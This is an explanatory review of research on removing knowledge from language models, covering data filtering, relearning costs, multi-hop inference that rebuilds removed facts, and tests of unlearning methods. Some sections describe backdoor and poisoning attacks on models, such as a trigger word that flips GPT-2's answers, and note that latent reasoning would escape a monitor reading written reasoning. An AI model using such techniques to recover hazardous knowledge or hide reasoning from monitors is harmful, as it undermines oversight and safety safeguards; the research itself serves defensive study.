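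One can also fairly object to saying that more was removed from the suppressed model. A filtered model may already contain almost no medical knowledge, in which case suppression adds an obstacle to learning it rather than removing more knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi don't know which explanation is right and suggest studying the models' internal signals to find out. For a developer who publishes a model's parameters, an obstacle may be just as useful as missing knowledge, provided it lasts.

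### Why the recovery costs differ

The published recovery costs range from about a hundred thousand tokens to roughly a billion.

| Experiment | What the filter removed | When the model counts as recovered | Further training | Approximate computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtering only | Medical documents, 20% of tokens | It predicts medical articles as well as the unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens | Under 1 cent |
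| The same, with suppression | The same | The same | 2.09 million tokens | 4 cents |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Documents with hazardous-biology terms, 8.42% of documents | No fixed target, since the researchers tracked quiz scores up to a limit | Up to 305 million tokens | $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins and their relatives, 4.8% of entries | It predicts viral proteins as well as the unfiltered model | Roughly 1 billion tokens | $47 to $79 |

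Maiwald and colleagues give the dollar figures for both the O'Brien models and their own. The figures for the medical models are rough estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token and the protein study's price per chip-hour. On those assumptions, the twentyfold gain from suppression adds about four cents to an attacker's costs. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that attacks defeated every method they tested and that the budgets were small in absolute terms.

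Much of the difference comes from different definitions of recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, which presumably takes far less text than learning enough facts to pass an exam. The target also depends on the unfiltered model. A language model with a billion parameters and modest training learns little medicine, so a filtered model can easily match it. An attacker who wanted expert knowledge would have to get the filtered model well past that level, and none of these experiments measures how far.

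A filter's effect depends on the gap it leaves. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed a fifth of all tokens but left scattered medical text in the remaining documents. Their token filter left a larger gap, which took twice as long to close. In the protein study, the gap also varied within a topic. At 650 million parameters, regaining performance on viruses that infect bacteria, together with unclassified ones, took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, while regaining it on influenza A took at most 0.6.

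Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less further training, as a share of their pretraining, to relearn a filtered topic, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need more. Part of the disagreement is probably because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more pretraining text, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the pretraining text grew about ninefold from the smallest model to the largest, but the training needed to relearn the topic after plain document filtering stayed near 0.1 million tokens, so it fell sharply as a share of pretraining.

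The denominator doesn't explain everything, because the number of tokens itself rose with model size in at least part of the protein study. Larger protein models learned more from each step of further training, but they also had a bigger gap to close.

Computation may not be the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run a hundred steps of further training can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data could be the bottleneck, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and more dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect. Data on viral proteins is easy to obtain, however, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them.

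### A filtered model in production

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used a form of filtering on an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

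According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising during later training. It traced the rise to security-related text in a general dataset and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The company removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

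Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still gained 47.7 percentage points over K3, compared with 57.2 for the version without cuts, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

This is a much weaker intervention than the others, because Moonshot didn't train the model from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with much more computation spent on the later stages of training, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. The released model is therefore the retrained reference only for the material cut from those later stages.

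General programming skill probably explains much of the rest. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading code closely and working out what it does with unusual input, skills that ordinary programming also teaches. Filtering out everything that supports hacking might therefore remove most of what makes the model a good programmer. Moonshot's comparison can't show how much of the 81% comes from general skill and how much from K3's earlier training.

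O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the training data, such as the details of a laboratory technique. They don't expect it to prevent general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests, because these require no special knowledge. In earlier studies by other groups, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. Hacking falls somewhere between these two cases because it depends on both precise facts about software and a broad skill.

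### What the proxy tasks leave out

None of these experiments measures whether a person could do more harm with one model than with another. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Medicine may be a poor stand-in for those abilities because medical text is common and a working knowledge of medicine draws on thousands of sources. A rare weapons technique might be easier to filter out because few documents describe it, or harder because a classifier has few examples to learn from.

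The WMDP questions come closer to measuring the risk of misuse, but they test only factual knowledge. Misuse might also require planning, interpreting images or using software tools. In the protein study, the scores measure how well a model predicts viral sequences and mutations. Maiwald and colleagues say no benchmark yet converts a change in such scores into a level of biological risk.

The tests can also miss the same material as the filter. Glarou and Jaggi used the same classifier to remove medical documents and to sort some of their test documents into medical and general. Any branch of medicine the classifier fails to recognize would stay in the training data and be missing from the medical part of that test. They added outside exams and article collections for this reason, but those don't cover every branch either.

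When one attack fails to recover filtered knowledge, another might still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues expect that other attacks would recover more from their models, so the 305 million tokens in their test aren't a guaranteed minimum for recovering the knowledge.

The largest language model trained from scratch in these studies had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Filtering was more effective for larger models within the range that Rathi and Radford tested, but they warn that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through a filter, or from a handful of examples in its prompt.

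## Rebuilding removed knowledge from what remains

A filter can remove every passage that states a fact and still leave passages that imply it. If A and B together imply C, a model that keeps A, B and the ability to reason can work out C. This is true whether the developer kept C out of the training data or removed it from a trained model.

### Four ways to remove one fact

Suppose C is the fact that a certain virus can infect lung cells, and the model also knows four other facts:

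- A: The virus attaches to a particular receptor.
- B: Lung cells carry that receptor.
- D: A related virus infects lung cells.
- E: The two viruses have the same surface protein.

A and B together imply C, and so do D and E. In real biology, each pair would be strong evidence for C rather than proof, but treating them as proofs is simpler for now.

To stop the model from recovering C, a developer has to remove C itself and at least one fact from each pair. There are four minimal choices: A and D, A and E, B and D, or B and E. Each is minimal because restoring either fact would make C recoverable again. Each also removes two facts that nobody asked to remove. A pharmacologist, for instance, might need B, the fact that lung cells carry the receptor.

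With ten separate pairs, the developer would have to remove ten extra facts, one from each pair, and could choose them in 1,024 ways. The developer would have to remove fewer if several pairs share a fact, and more if other facts imply A or B.

Blocking only some of the routes to a fact does little to prevent its recovery. Suppose the model recalls each of the four facts 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then recalls both facts in a given pair 81% of the time, and both facts in at least one of the two pairs about 96% of the time. Removing A alone lowers the chance of recovering C only from about 96% to 81%.

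The developer could instead try to remove the model's ability to combine facts, but a model that couldn't combine any two facts would be useless. Training the model never to combine fact A with fact B is less drastic, but the model would have to learn an odd exception to a general skill, and the exception might not hold when a question is rephrased. A user could also ask for A and B separately and draw the conclusion without the model's help.

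Recovering C in this way is not a failure of data removal, because a model retrained without the only paper that states C would still have A, B, D and E. Preventing a model from recovering C is capability removal applied to a single fact.

### Measuring removal across linked facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this stricter goal *deep unlearning*. Let K be the facts that the model knows, U the facts that a method removes, and R a set of logical rules. Everything that follows from the remaining facts by repeated use of the rules is their deductive closure, Ω(K \ U, R). Deep unlearning of C requires that

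C ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

To test it, the researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for deducing facts from other facts. For example, if Camila's husband is Xavier, and Xavier is Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child. For more than half of the facts, a search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. Removing a single fact could require removing more than ten others.

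The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on these facts and tried four unlearning methods on 55 family relationships, one at a time. *Recall* is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set it covered best. *Accuracy* is the share of all the other facts that the model kept. No method reached 80% on both. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 did best, keeping 77% of the other facts after removing at least 80% of a minimal set. When only the target fact had to be removed, gradient ascent removed it with little loss of other facts.

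The damage was mostly to related facts. On the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved over 80% of the biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs, but only about 60% of the family relationships.

Real facts rarely follow from strict rules, and even the family rule above fails for stepchildren. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore allowed for uncertain inferences. They took 200 real facts that each of two models knew, from a public database built on Wikipedia, and applied several unlearning methods. They then collected the related facts that the model still held with some confidence, and had a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, rate from 0 to 5 how well it could infer the fact targeted for unlearning from them. By this measure, unlearning was at least 20% less effective in most settings than when they tested the target fact alone, and over 30% less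 effective in more than half.

In one case, a model no longer assigned high confidence to the fact that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still linked the firm to a property company and the company to the building, and from these links o4-mini inferred that the firm had created the building. That inference is more a good guess than a deduction, since a property company can hire different architects for different buildings. The test therefore counts some facts as recoverable that would pass the stricter test of Wu and colleagues.

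Effective removal again damaged nearby knowledge. In the settings that left at least 80% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged, the best method reduced the target's inferability by about 59%. Two settings reduced it by over 90%, but they left only 18% and 61% of the neighbouring answers unchanged.

### Choosing which facts to lose

A developer who has to remove supporting facts can choose which ones to remove. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) search a model for chains of facts that support the target. They then find the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, and pick the one with the lowest total confidence, called a minimum cut. If the model's confidence is 0.9 in A, 0.6 in B, 0.8 in D and 0.7 in E, the minimum cut is B and E, with a total of 1.3.

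The test used relationships between Harry Potter characters, taking the 100 targets with the most supporting chains in each of two recent models. The results below are for a method that lowers the probability of the forget set while training on other text so the model retains it. An effectiveness of 0 means the supporting chains are as strong as before, and 1 means all of them are broken.

| What the method removes | Qwen3.5-27B, effectiveness | Qwen3.5-27B, nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B, effectiveness | Gemma 4 31B, nearby answers unchanged |
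| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the target facts | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| The targets and every supporting fact found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| The targets and a minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

The minimum cut worked well on Qwen but left much of the supporting knowledge in Gemma, possibly because a cut can break only the chains that the search finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a knowledge graph built from the books contained 2,794 that were also present in the model. The method also got worse with more targets, with average effectiveness on Qwen falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

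A model's confidence in a fact is also a doubtful measure of the harm done by removing it. The model may have only moderate confidence in a fact that is very important to medicine, and the minimum cut would tend to remove that fact.

### Whether the model draws the conclusion itself

These tests measure whether the supporting facts survive, but someone other than the model has to combine them. A model that can write out its steps can often combine them itself, by recalling A, then B, and then stating C. Answering immediately, with neither fact in the prompt, is harder. Drawing a conclusion from facts in separate training documents, with none of them in the prompt, is called *out-of-context reasoning*. It matters to developers because it would leave no trace in the written reasoning that a monitor reads.

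Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could infer a censored fact from scattered hints. They chose five cities, including Paris and Lagos, and gave each a meaningless label such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, each giving the distance or direction between the labelled city and a known one. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained random errors. No example named the labelled city, but the model named it correctly 56% of the time when asked. The model could also use this knowledge, choosing the correct local food over dishes from neighbouring countries with 57% probability.

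They tested the same ability with four other tasks:

| Task | What a training example contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition | Correct for most simple functions, weaker on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, with no names | Which two functions were in use | Poor, though better than the baseline |
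| Coins | Results of flipping a biased coin | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models leaned towards the right bias |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden values, each 0 or 1, was odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value, on average |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given. Putting up to 200 examples in GPT-3.5's prompt worked less well than training on them, so the models probably formed the conclusion during training rather than when asked.

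The city task suggests that data filtering can miss documents that look harmless individually but together reveal what was removed. A classifier that searched the examples for mentions of Paris would find nothing to delete. But the task was much easier than recovering hazardous biology. Every training example was about the hidden facts, and the model had already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to what it had learned. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to show this ability in situations that mattered for safety.

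### Failures to combine separate facts

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* that models often can't combine even two facts. They invented people with names like "BlissfulHarbor" and trained models on their birth years and on which of them shared a birth year. If one person was born in 2000 and another was born in the same year, the model should be able to give the second person's birth year.

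Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, scored 5% on this task, no better than chance. Its scores on six such tasks were all within about two percentage points of chance, and putting the two facts next to each other in the training text hardly helped. When the facts were in the prompt, it got 85% to 100% right. Training on worked examples of the reasoning made little difference. Training the model to recall the relevant facts before answering helped when those facts were birth years, but not when they were links between people. The main difficulty therefore seems to be recalling the facts, especially relationships.

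These results may underestimate what a model can do after unlearning. Hu and colleagues taught the facts in a short round of fine-tuning, but facts that survive unlearning usually come from a model's main training, where many documents may have repeated them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) found that this difference matters. Models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could succeed when one of the facts was real.

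### Inferring a cause from what it produces

In the birth-year task, the conclusion follows from the facts. Abduction instead infers the most likely explanation for an observation, as a doctor infers an illness from its symptoms. To test this, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any sample conversations. "Pangolin" always answers in German, "Albatross" gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and "Axolotl" uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put sample answers in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

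GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German answers, but it already favoured that name, using it 49% of the time without any samples. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o step by step to use more words that begin with vowels. A version first trained on the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, compared with seven for a version without that training. Leaving a description of a behaviour in the training data might therefore make that behaviour easier to teach later, even if a filter has removed every example of it. This evidence is only suggestive because the experiment tested one model and one behaviour.

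### The trend in 2026

Newer models can combine more facts without writing out their reasoning. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reported a test of this using facts that models already know. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death, so the model has to find the age and then the element. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. On three-hop questions the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and on four-hop questions every model was at or near chance. Meaningless filler, in this case counting from 1 to 300 before answering, raised the scores of the two newer models. There is also a small chance that Gemini used hidden reasoning, since users can't switch its reasoning off.

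Later models can chain more facts together. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage four or five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one question, the model has to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport honours, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. On a longer version that starts from Einstein's birthplace and reaches Belgrade by way of a river, Astra's score fell to 20% and Sol's to zero. Subramani wrote only 24 questions and describes the comparison as unsystematic, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one.

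Small models still lack this skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, that could give a person's birth year almost perfectly when asked directly. When they had to work it out through a second person, only the largest reached about 50%, and most of the models' advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

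Large models, at least, are therefore getting better at combining facts they know. But none of these tests involved removing a fact first. Nobody appears to have repeated the hidden-city experiment on a 2026 model, so it is unclear how much better such models would be at inferring a fact from thousands of scattered hints.

### Supplying the missing piece in the prompt

Users can also put removed knowledge back through the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. A cat is anything with certain ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, as if the model had never trained on it. A user then writes in the prompt that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have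 to remove "big" or "striped", and the model would then know less about zebras.

They make the same argument about explosives. A model that has never trained on the word "bomb" might still work out how to make a bomb if a user describes the properties the substance should have and the model knows enough chemistry. They conclude that a developer also needs to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They report no experiments, and they apply the argument only to unwanted knowledge, not to privacy.

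This is more worrying the less the user has to supply. Someone who pastes a full set of instructions into the prompt already has them, so the model adds little. The tiger example is similar, because the user's definition contains nearly all there is to know. The explosives example is more serious because the user would only need to describe the goal briefly, and the model would do the difficult part.

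Shumailov and colleagues also say that no unlearning method can remove knowledge better than never training on it. This is true by definition for data removal, but experiments that added circuit breaking or suppression to data filtering showed that the claim is too strong for capability removal.

### One person's illness and other people's data

A model can also infer removed personal information from the data that remains. Suppose a patients' group has a web page that lists a choir secretary as a member with type 2 diabetes, and she has that page removed from the training data. An old choir newsletter still in the data mentions that she takes metformin, a common drug for the disease. A model that has learned from other people's data what metformin treats can infer that she probably has diabetes.

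Removing her medical record as well would make almost no difference. If the training data contains the records of 10,000 people who take metformin, and 9,500 of them, including her, have type 2 diabetes, the model's best estimate of the chance that anyone on the drug has the disease is 95%. For the retrained reference, which never saw her record, the estimate is 9,499 / 9,999, or 94.9995%. Even a method that removed her record perfectly would therefore leave her diagnosis almost as easy to guess as before.

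The inference needs one fact about her and one about people in general. The fact about her is in the newsletter, so adding the newsletter to the forget set would block this route with little effect on anyone else. Removing the general fact instead would leave the model unable to tell other people what metformin is for. Even with the newsletter removed, the model could make the inference again if a user mentioned her prescription in the prompt, and there might be nothing about her left in the model to remove. Only output suppression, such as training the model not to speculate about a named person's health, would still help. It would also protect people for whom the guess is wrong, who in this example are one in twenty of those who take the drug.

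### Which facts can stay removed

Even a model that reasons very well can recover a removed fact only if the remaining facts imply it or make it likely, so good reasoning does not make every fact impossible to remove.

Removing knowledge so that it can't be rebuilt is hardest in densely linked sciences. A model could infer how a virus enters cells from many combinations of facts about receptors, membranes and related viruses, and most of these facts have legitimate uses. Preventing every such inference would mean removing much of the surrounding biology, as happened on a small scale with the family trees and the Harry Potter characters. A developer unwilling to lose that much can still make the knowledge harder to reach, but shouldn't expect it to be gone. As models get better at long chains of inference, they will also be able to rebuild the knowledge from less directly related facts.

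A model can't rebuild an isolated fact from what remains after unlearning. For example, nothing else about a village, its choir or the choir's secretary implies the last seven digits of her phone number, so even a perfect reasoner could only guess them. Some other contact details can be inferred. If the secretary's employer gives everyone an email address of the form first name, dot, surname, a model can work out hers from her name and a colleague's address.

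Scientific details can also be isolated from the rest of what a model knows. Suppose researchers know that an enzyme works best at 57 degrees only because they measured it. A model might use general chemistry to estimate a plausible range, but it couldn't deduce the exact figure. Removing a detail like this can therefore leave a gap even in a model that reasons very well.

Removing a detail leaves a lasting gap only if the data that depends on it is also removed. In another version of the functions task, Treutlein and colleagues used arbitrary constants with magnitudes up to 1,000, and GPT-3.5 could still recover functions such as x + 883 from their inputs and outputs. If other papers report how fast the enzyme works at 50, 55, 60 and 65 degrees, a model could estimate the best temperature without any document that states it, so the developer would have to remove those measurements too. Even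 then, someone with a laboratory could ask the model how to design the experiment and measure the temperature again.

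## Tests of unlearning methods applied to finished models

Developers who can't afford to retrain usually adjust a finished model's parameters with a short round of further training. This might remove the influence of the forget set, remove a capability, or only change the model's usual answers. Accuracy on questions about the forget set can drop in all three cases, so a low score doesn't show which one happened.

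### What three common methods optimise

*Gradient ascent* reverses the training step to raise L_F, the model's average loss on the forget set. A common version, gradient difference, also trains normally on other text by minimizing −L_F + L_R, where L_R is the loss on that text. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so it raises L_F past the retrained reference's loss on the forget set unless the operator stops it in time.

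*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) treats each text in the forget set as an answer that the model should favour less than it originally did. Its updates push in the same direction as gradient ascent, but each has the weight

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a setting. The weight starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before. The updates therefore fade as the text becomes less likely, which limits the damage to the rest of the model.

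*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, changes a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. It pushes the activations at chosen layers towards a random direction when the model processes text about the topic to be forgotten, and keeps them close to the original model's on other text. The hope is that scrambling the activations will stop the model from using what it knows about the topic.

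None of these objectives includes the retrained reference. Gradient ascent and NPO aim to make particular texts unlikely, and RMU aims to disrupt processing of a topic. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, point out that researchers often use similar methods for requests to remove data and requests to remove capabilities, although the forget set means something different in each. In privacy work it is part of the training data, while in capability work it is a collection of examples of the unwanted skill, which need not have been in the training data.

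### Asking for the same fact in different ways

If an edit has removed a fact, the model should fail every question about it, including questions unlike those used in the edit. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, using 25 facts about the *Challenger* disaster and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. For example, a direct question asked how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, and the reverse question asked which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. They counted a fact as known if the model revealed it in response to any of several rewordings of a question.

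The original model answered correctly for 92% of the facts when asked directly and 100% when asked in reverse. After NPO with training questions adapted from an earlier benchmark, the figures were 16% and 92%. After RMU, they were 4% and 100%. Both edits had mostly trained the model not to answer direct questions.

The results depended heavily on the training questions. When the edit also used reverse questions and many nearby facts for the model to keep, the score on reverse questions fell to zero with NPO but stayed at 96% with RMU. Even a score of zero shows only that the model fails the questions in the test.

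Some edits also affected how models handled the word "Challenger" itself. The original model could identify the first letter to appear twice in the word, but the model edited with NPO incorrectly answered "C".

Automatic scores can also make an edit look more successful than it is. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that had memorized a private fact, the language an invented author writes in. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the correct answer, "English", from 0.98 to 0.06. The model's replies became strings of repeated words, but they still contained "English".

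### Poisoned training data

Poisoned data makes a good test of data removal because the bad behaviour comes only from the forget set. A model retrained without that set would not have the behaviour, so if it remains after unlearning, some of the poison's influence remains too.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 that judges film reviews, in most tests by altering 1.5% of the training data. They then gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of altered examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They used four kinds of poison:

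- **Targeted poison** makes the classifier give the wrong label to one particular picture.
- **A backdoor** makes GPT-2 give the attacker's chosen answer when a review contains a trigger word, such as "Disney".
- **Indiscriminate poison** lowers accuracy on everything.
- **Gaussian poison** adds faint random noise that has little effect on accuracy but leaves a trace in the parameters. The researchers keep a copy of the noise and measure how strongly the model's gradients line up with it. For a model that never trained on the noise, the average is about zero.

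No method removed all four kinds of poison. In one test, indiscriminate poison lowered an image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without the poison. Further training on the clean data raised accuracy to 87.7%, but this method usually failed against targeted and Gaussian poison. Gradient ascent helped against those two kinds in the image classifier but not in GPT-2, and when used against indiscriminate poison, it lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance. Most of the methods had appeared to work well on a standard membership inference test.

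Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures, based on experiments with simpler models. Poison moves the parameters much further than the same amount of ordinary data, so undoing it takes more steps. It also moves them in directions that clean data hardly affects, so further training on clean data does little to move them back. The choir's page would presumably move the parameters much less. A method that fails on poison might therefore still work on an ordinary request, but the failures show that these methods can leave influence behind even with a perfect forget set. *MUBox* (2025) ran similar tests on an image classifier and found that success also varied greatly with the type and amount of poison.

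An operator may find only some of the poisoned examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested this case by manipulating 1% of the training data and then retraining without some of the manipulated examples. Even leaving out 80% of them didn't remove the harmful effects, because the other 20% were still in the data. But when only 10% of the manipulated examples were known, a method that weakens the parameters most important to those examples removed one kind of backdoor.

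The retrained model kept the bad behaviour, although it met the standard for data removal exactly because it was the reference for the listed examples. The edited model moved away from its reference and lost the behaviour. It is the better choice for an operator who wants the backdoor gone, even though it is worse by the definition of data removal. The editing method was one of the eight that failed to remove all the poison in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, so its success depends on the attack.

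### Documents that share facts

The opposite problem arises when most of the forget set's content also appears in other documents. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark for this case. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list. All five documents cover the same 60 professors, and each also covers 12 who appear in no other document.

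The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on all five documents, then used nine versions of unlearning methods to remove one document. They also fine-tuned a separate model on the other four as the retrained reference for the fine-tuning data. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the wording of a model's answers matches that of the correct answers.

| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in one of the other documents |
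| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on all five documents | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Trained without the removed document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| After gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| After NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| After RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

Compared with the reference, the edited models kept too many of the facts meant to be removed and lost many that should have stayed. More editing would not solve this, because it would further lower the scores for shared facts. The last column partly reflects the experiment's design, because the researchers stopped each edit once that score fell below 70.

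Most methods stopped the model from reproducing the removed document's wording and changed general abilities such as arithmetic little. They mostly damaged knowledge close to the forget set. This makes sense for plain gradient ascent, because it treats every sentence of the document alike and never uses the retain set, which determines whether a fact is unique or shared. Adding ordinary training on retained text raised the score for shared facts from 50.7 to 63.7, still far below 98.3, and raised the score for unique facts from 24.3 to 38.2.

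Similarly, if a publisher asked to have one virology paper removed, the edited model might explain viral entry less well but still answer questions about the paper's findings.

### Requests that don't match what the model memorized

Benchmarks usually assume that the forget set lists exactly what the model memorized. But a person requesting removal can't see inside the model, so she might list her phone number without realizing that the model also memorized her address, or she might list details it never learned.

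In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated both mistakes with 20 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. The model had memorized ten facts about each author. One request listed five of these, and the other listed the same five plus five facts the model had never learned. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

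| Facts | Before | After requesting only memorized facts | After also requesting facts the model never learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorized and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Memorized but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The memorized facts left out of the unlearning request became less likely, but only by about as much as facts about other authors. The drop was therefore general damage rather than forgetting that spread between facts about the same person. When the request also included facts the model had never learned, it hardly helped the model forget the memorized ones and did much more damage to everything else.

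The gradients help explain the damage. One small step of gradient ascent on a forget set F changes the loss on any other set D by about

η · ⟨g_F, g_D⟩

where η is the step size, g_F and g_D are the gradients on the two sets, and the brackets mean multiplying them component by component and adding the results. If the value is large and positive, the step harms D as well as F. It was much larger for facts the model had never learned than for memorized facts. An update on a memorized fact can act mostly on whatever encodes that fact, but an update on an unknown fact has no such target and disturbs what the model uses for everything else.

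Removing data that a model never trained on requires no change, because the model already matches one retrained without that data, but gradient ascent changes the model anyway.

Kim, Lee and colleagues build a better list by questioning the model about a person, following up on its replies, splitting them into single claims and keeping those it repeats consistently. The resulting list covers what the model can output, whatever the source, and may include consistent mistakes. They acknowledge that the procedure doesn't show where a fact came from. It would suit the secretary if she wants her details gone from every reply, but it can't identify the forget set for a request to remove one web page.

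### How training presented the fact

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found that facts were harder to unlearn when they appeared more often in the training data. It tested this on versions of GPT-2 trained from scratch on fake biographies that appeared with different frequencies, and found a similar trend for real facts in OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

The wording of training text also affects how easily facts can be unlearned. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts and varied only how the text expressed them. Using three paraphrases of each fact in the forget set made those facts harder to remove without losing others, while using three paraphrases of each fact outside it made removal easier. Paraphrasing all the facts improved the overall trade-off between removing some facts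 and keeping the rest, perhaps because varied wording structures a model's knowledge in a way that makes single facts easier to target.

Removing one fact was also much harder if the training text mixed it into a passage with facts that had to stay. It was easier if each fact had its own sentence, and easier still if the request covered the whole passage. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest using separate passages for material that someone may later want removed. A company could do that with customer records in its own fine-tuning data, but could hardly do it with pages collected from the web.

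These results are discouraging for capability removal, because knowledge of virology comes from many documents that repeat the same facts in different words and mix them with harmless ones. The difficulty matters less for data removal, since a reference model retrained without the targeted data would usually still learn a frequent fact from other documents.

### Copying the outputs of a model that never saw the data

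A better editing method might avoid all these failures, and in the ideal case the edited model would give the same outputs as the retrained reference. Lee and colleagues tested whether even that would be enough. They could do this because their models were small enough to train the reference as well:

1. They trained an original model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean.
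2. They trained a second model of the same design on the English text alone. This is the retrained reference for a forget set of all the Korean text.
3. They trained the original model further until its next-token probabilities on English and Korean text were almost identical to the reference's.
4. They trained a fresh network, with random starting parameters, to match the same probabilities.
5. They trained all three on Korean for 500 steps, using several learning rates, and compared the fastest recoveries.

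They measured the match in steps 3 and 4 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities. It fell close to zero for both matched models, so their predictions on ordinary text would have been hard to tell apart from the reference model's.

With further training, the original model regained its Korean much faster than the reference learned it, even though their outputs had been nearly the same before. The fresh network learned Korean at about the same speed as the reference. The researchers got the same pattern with arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

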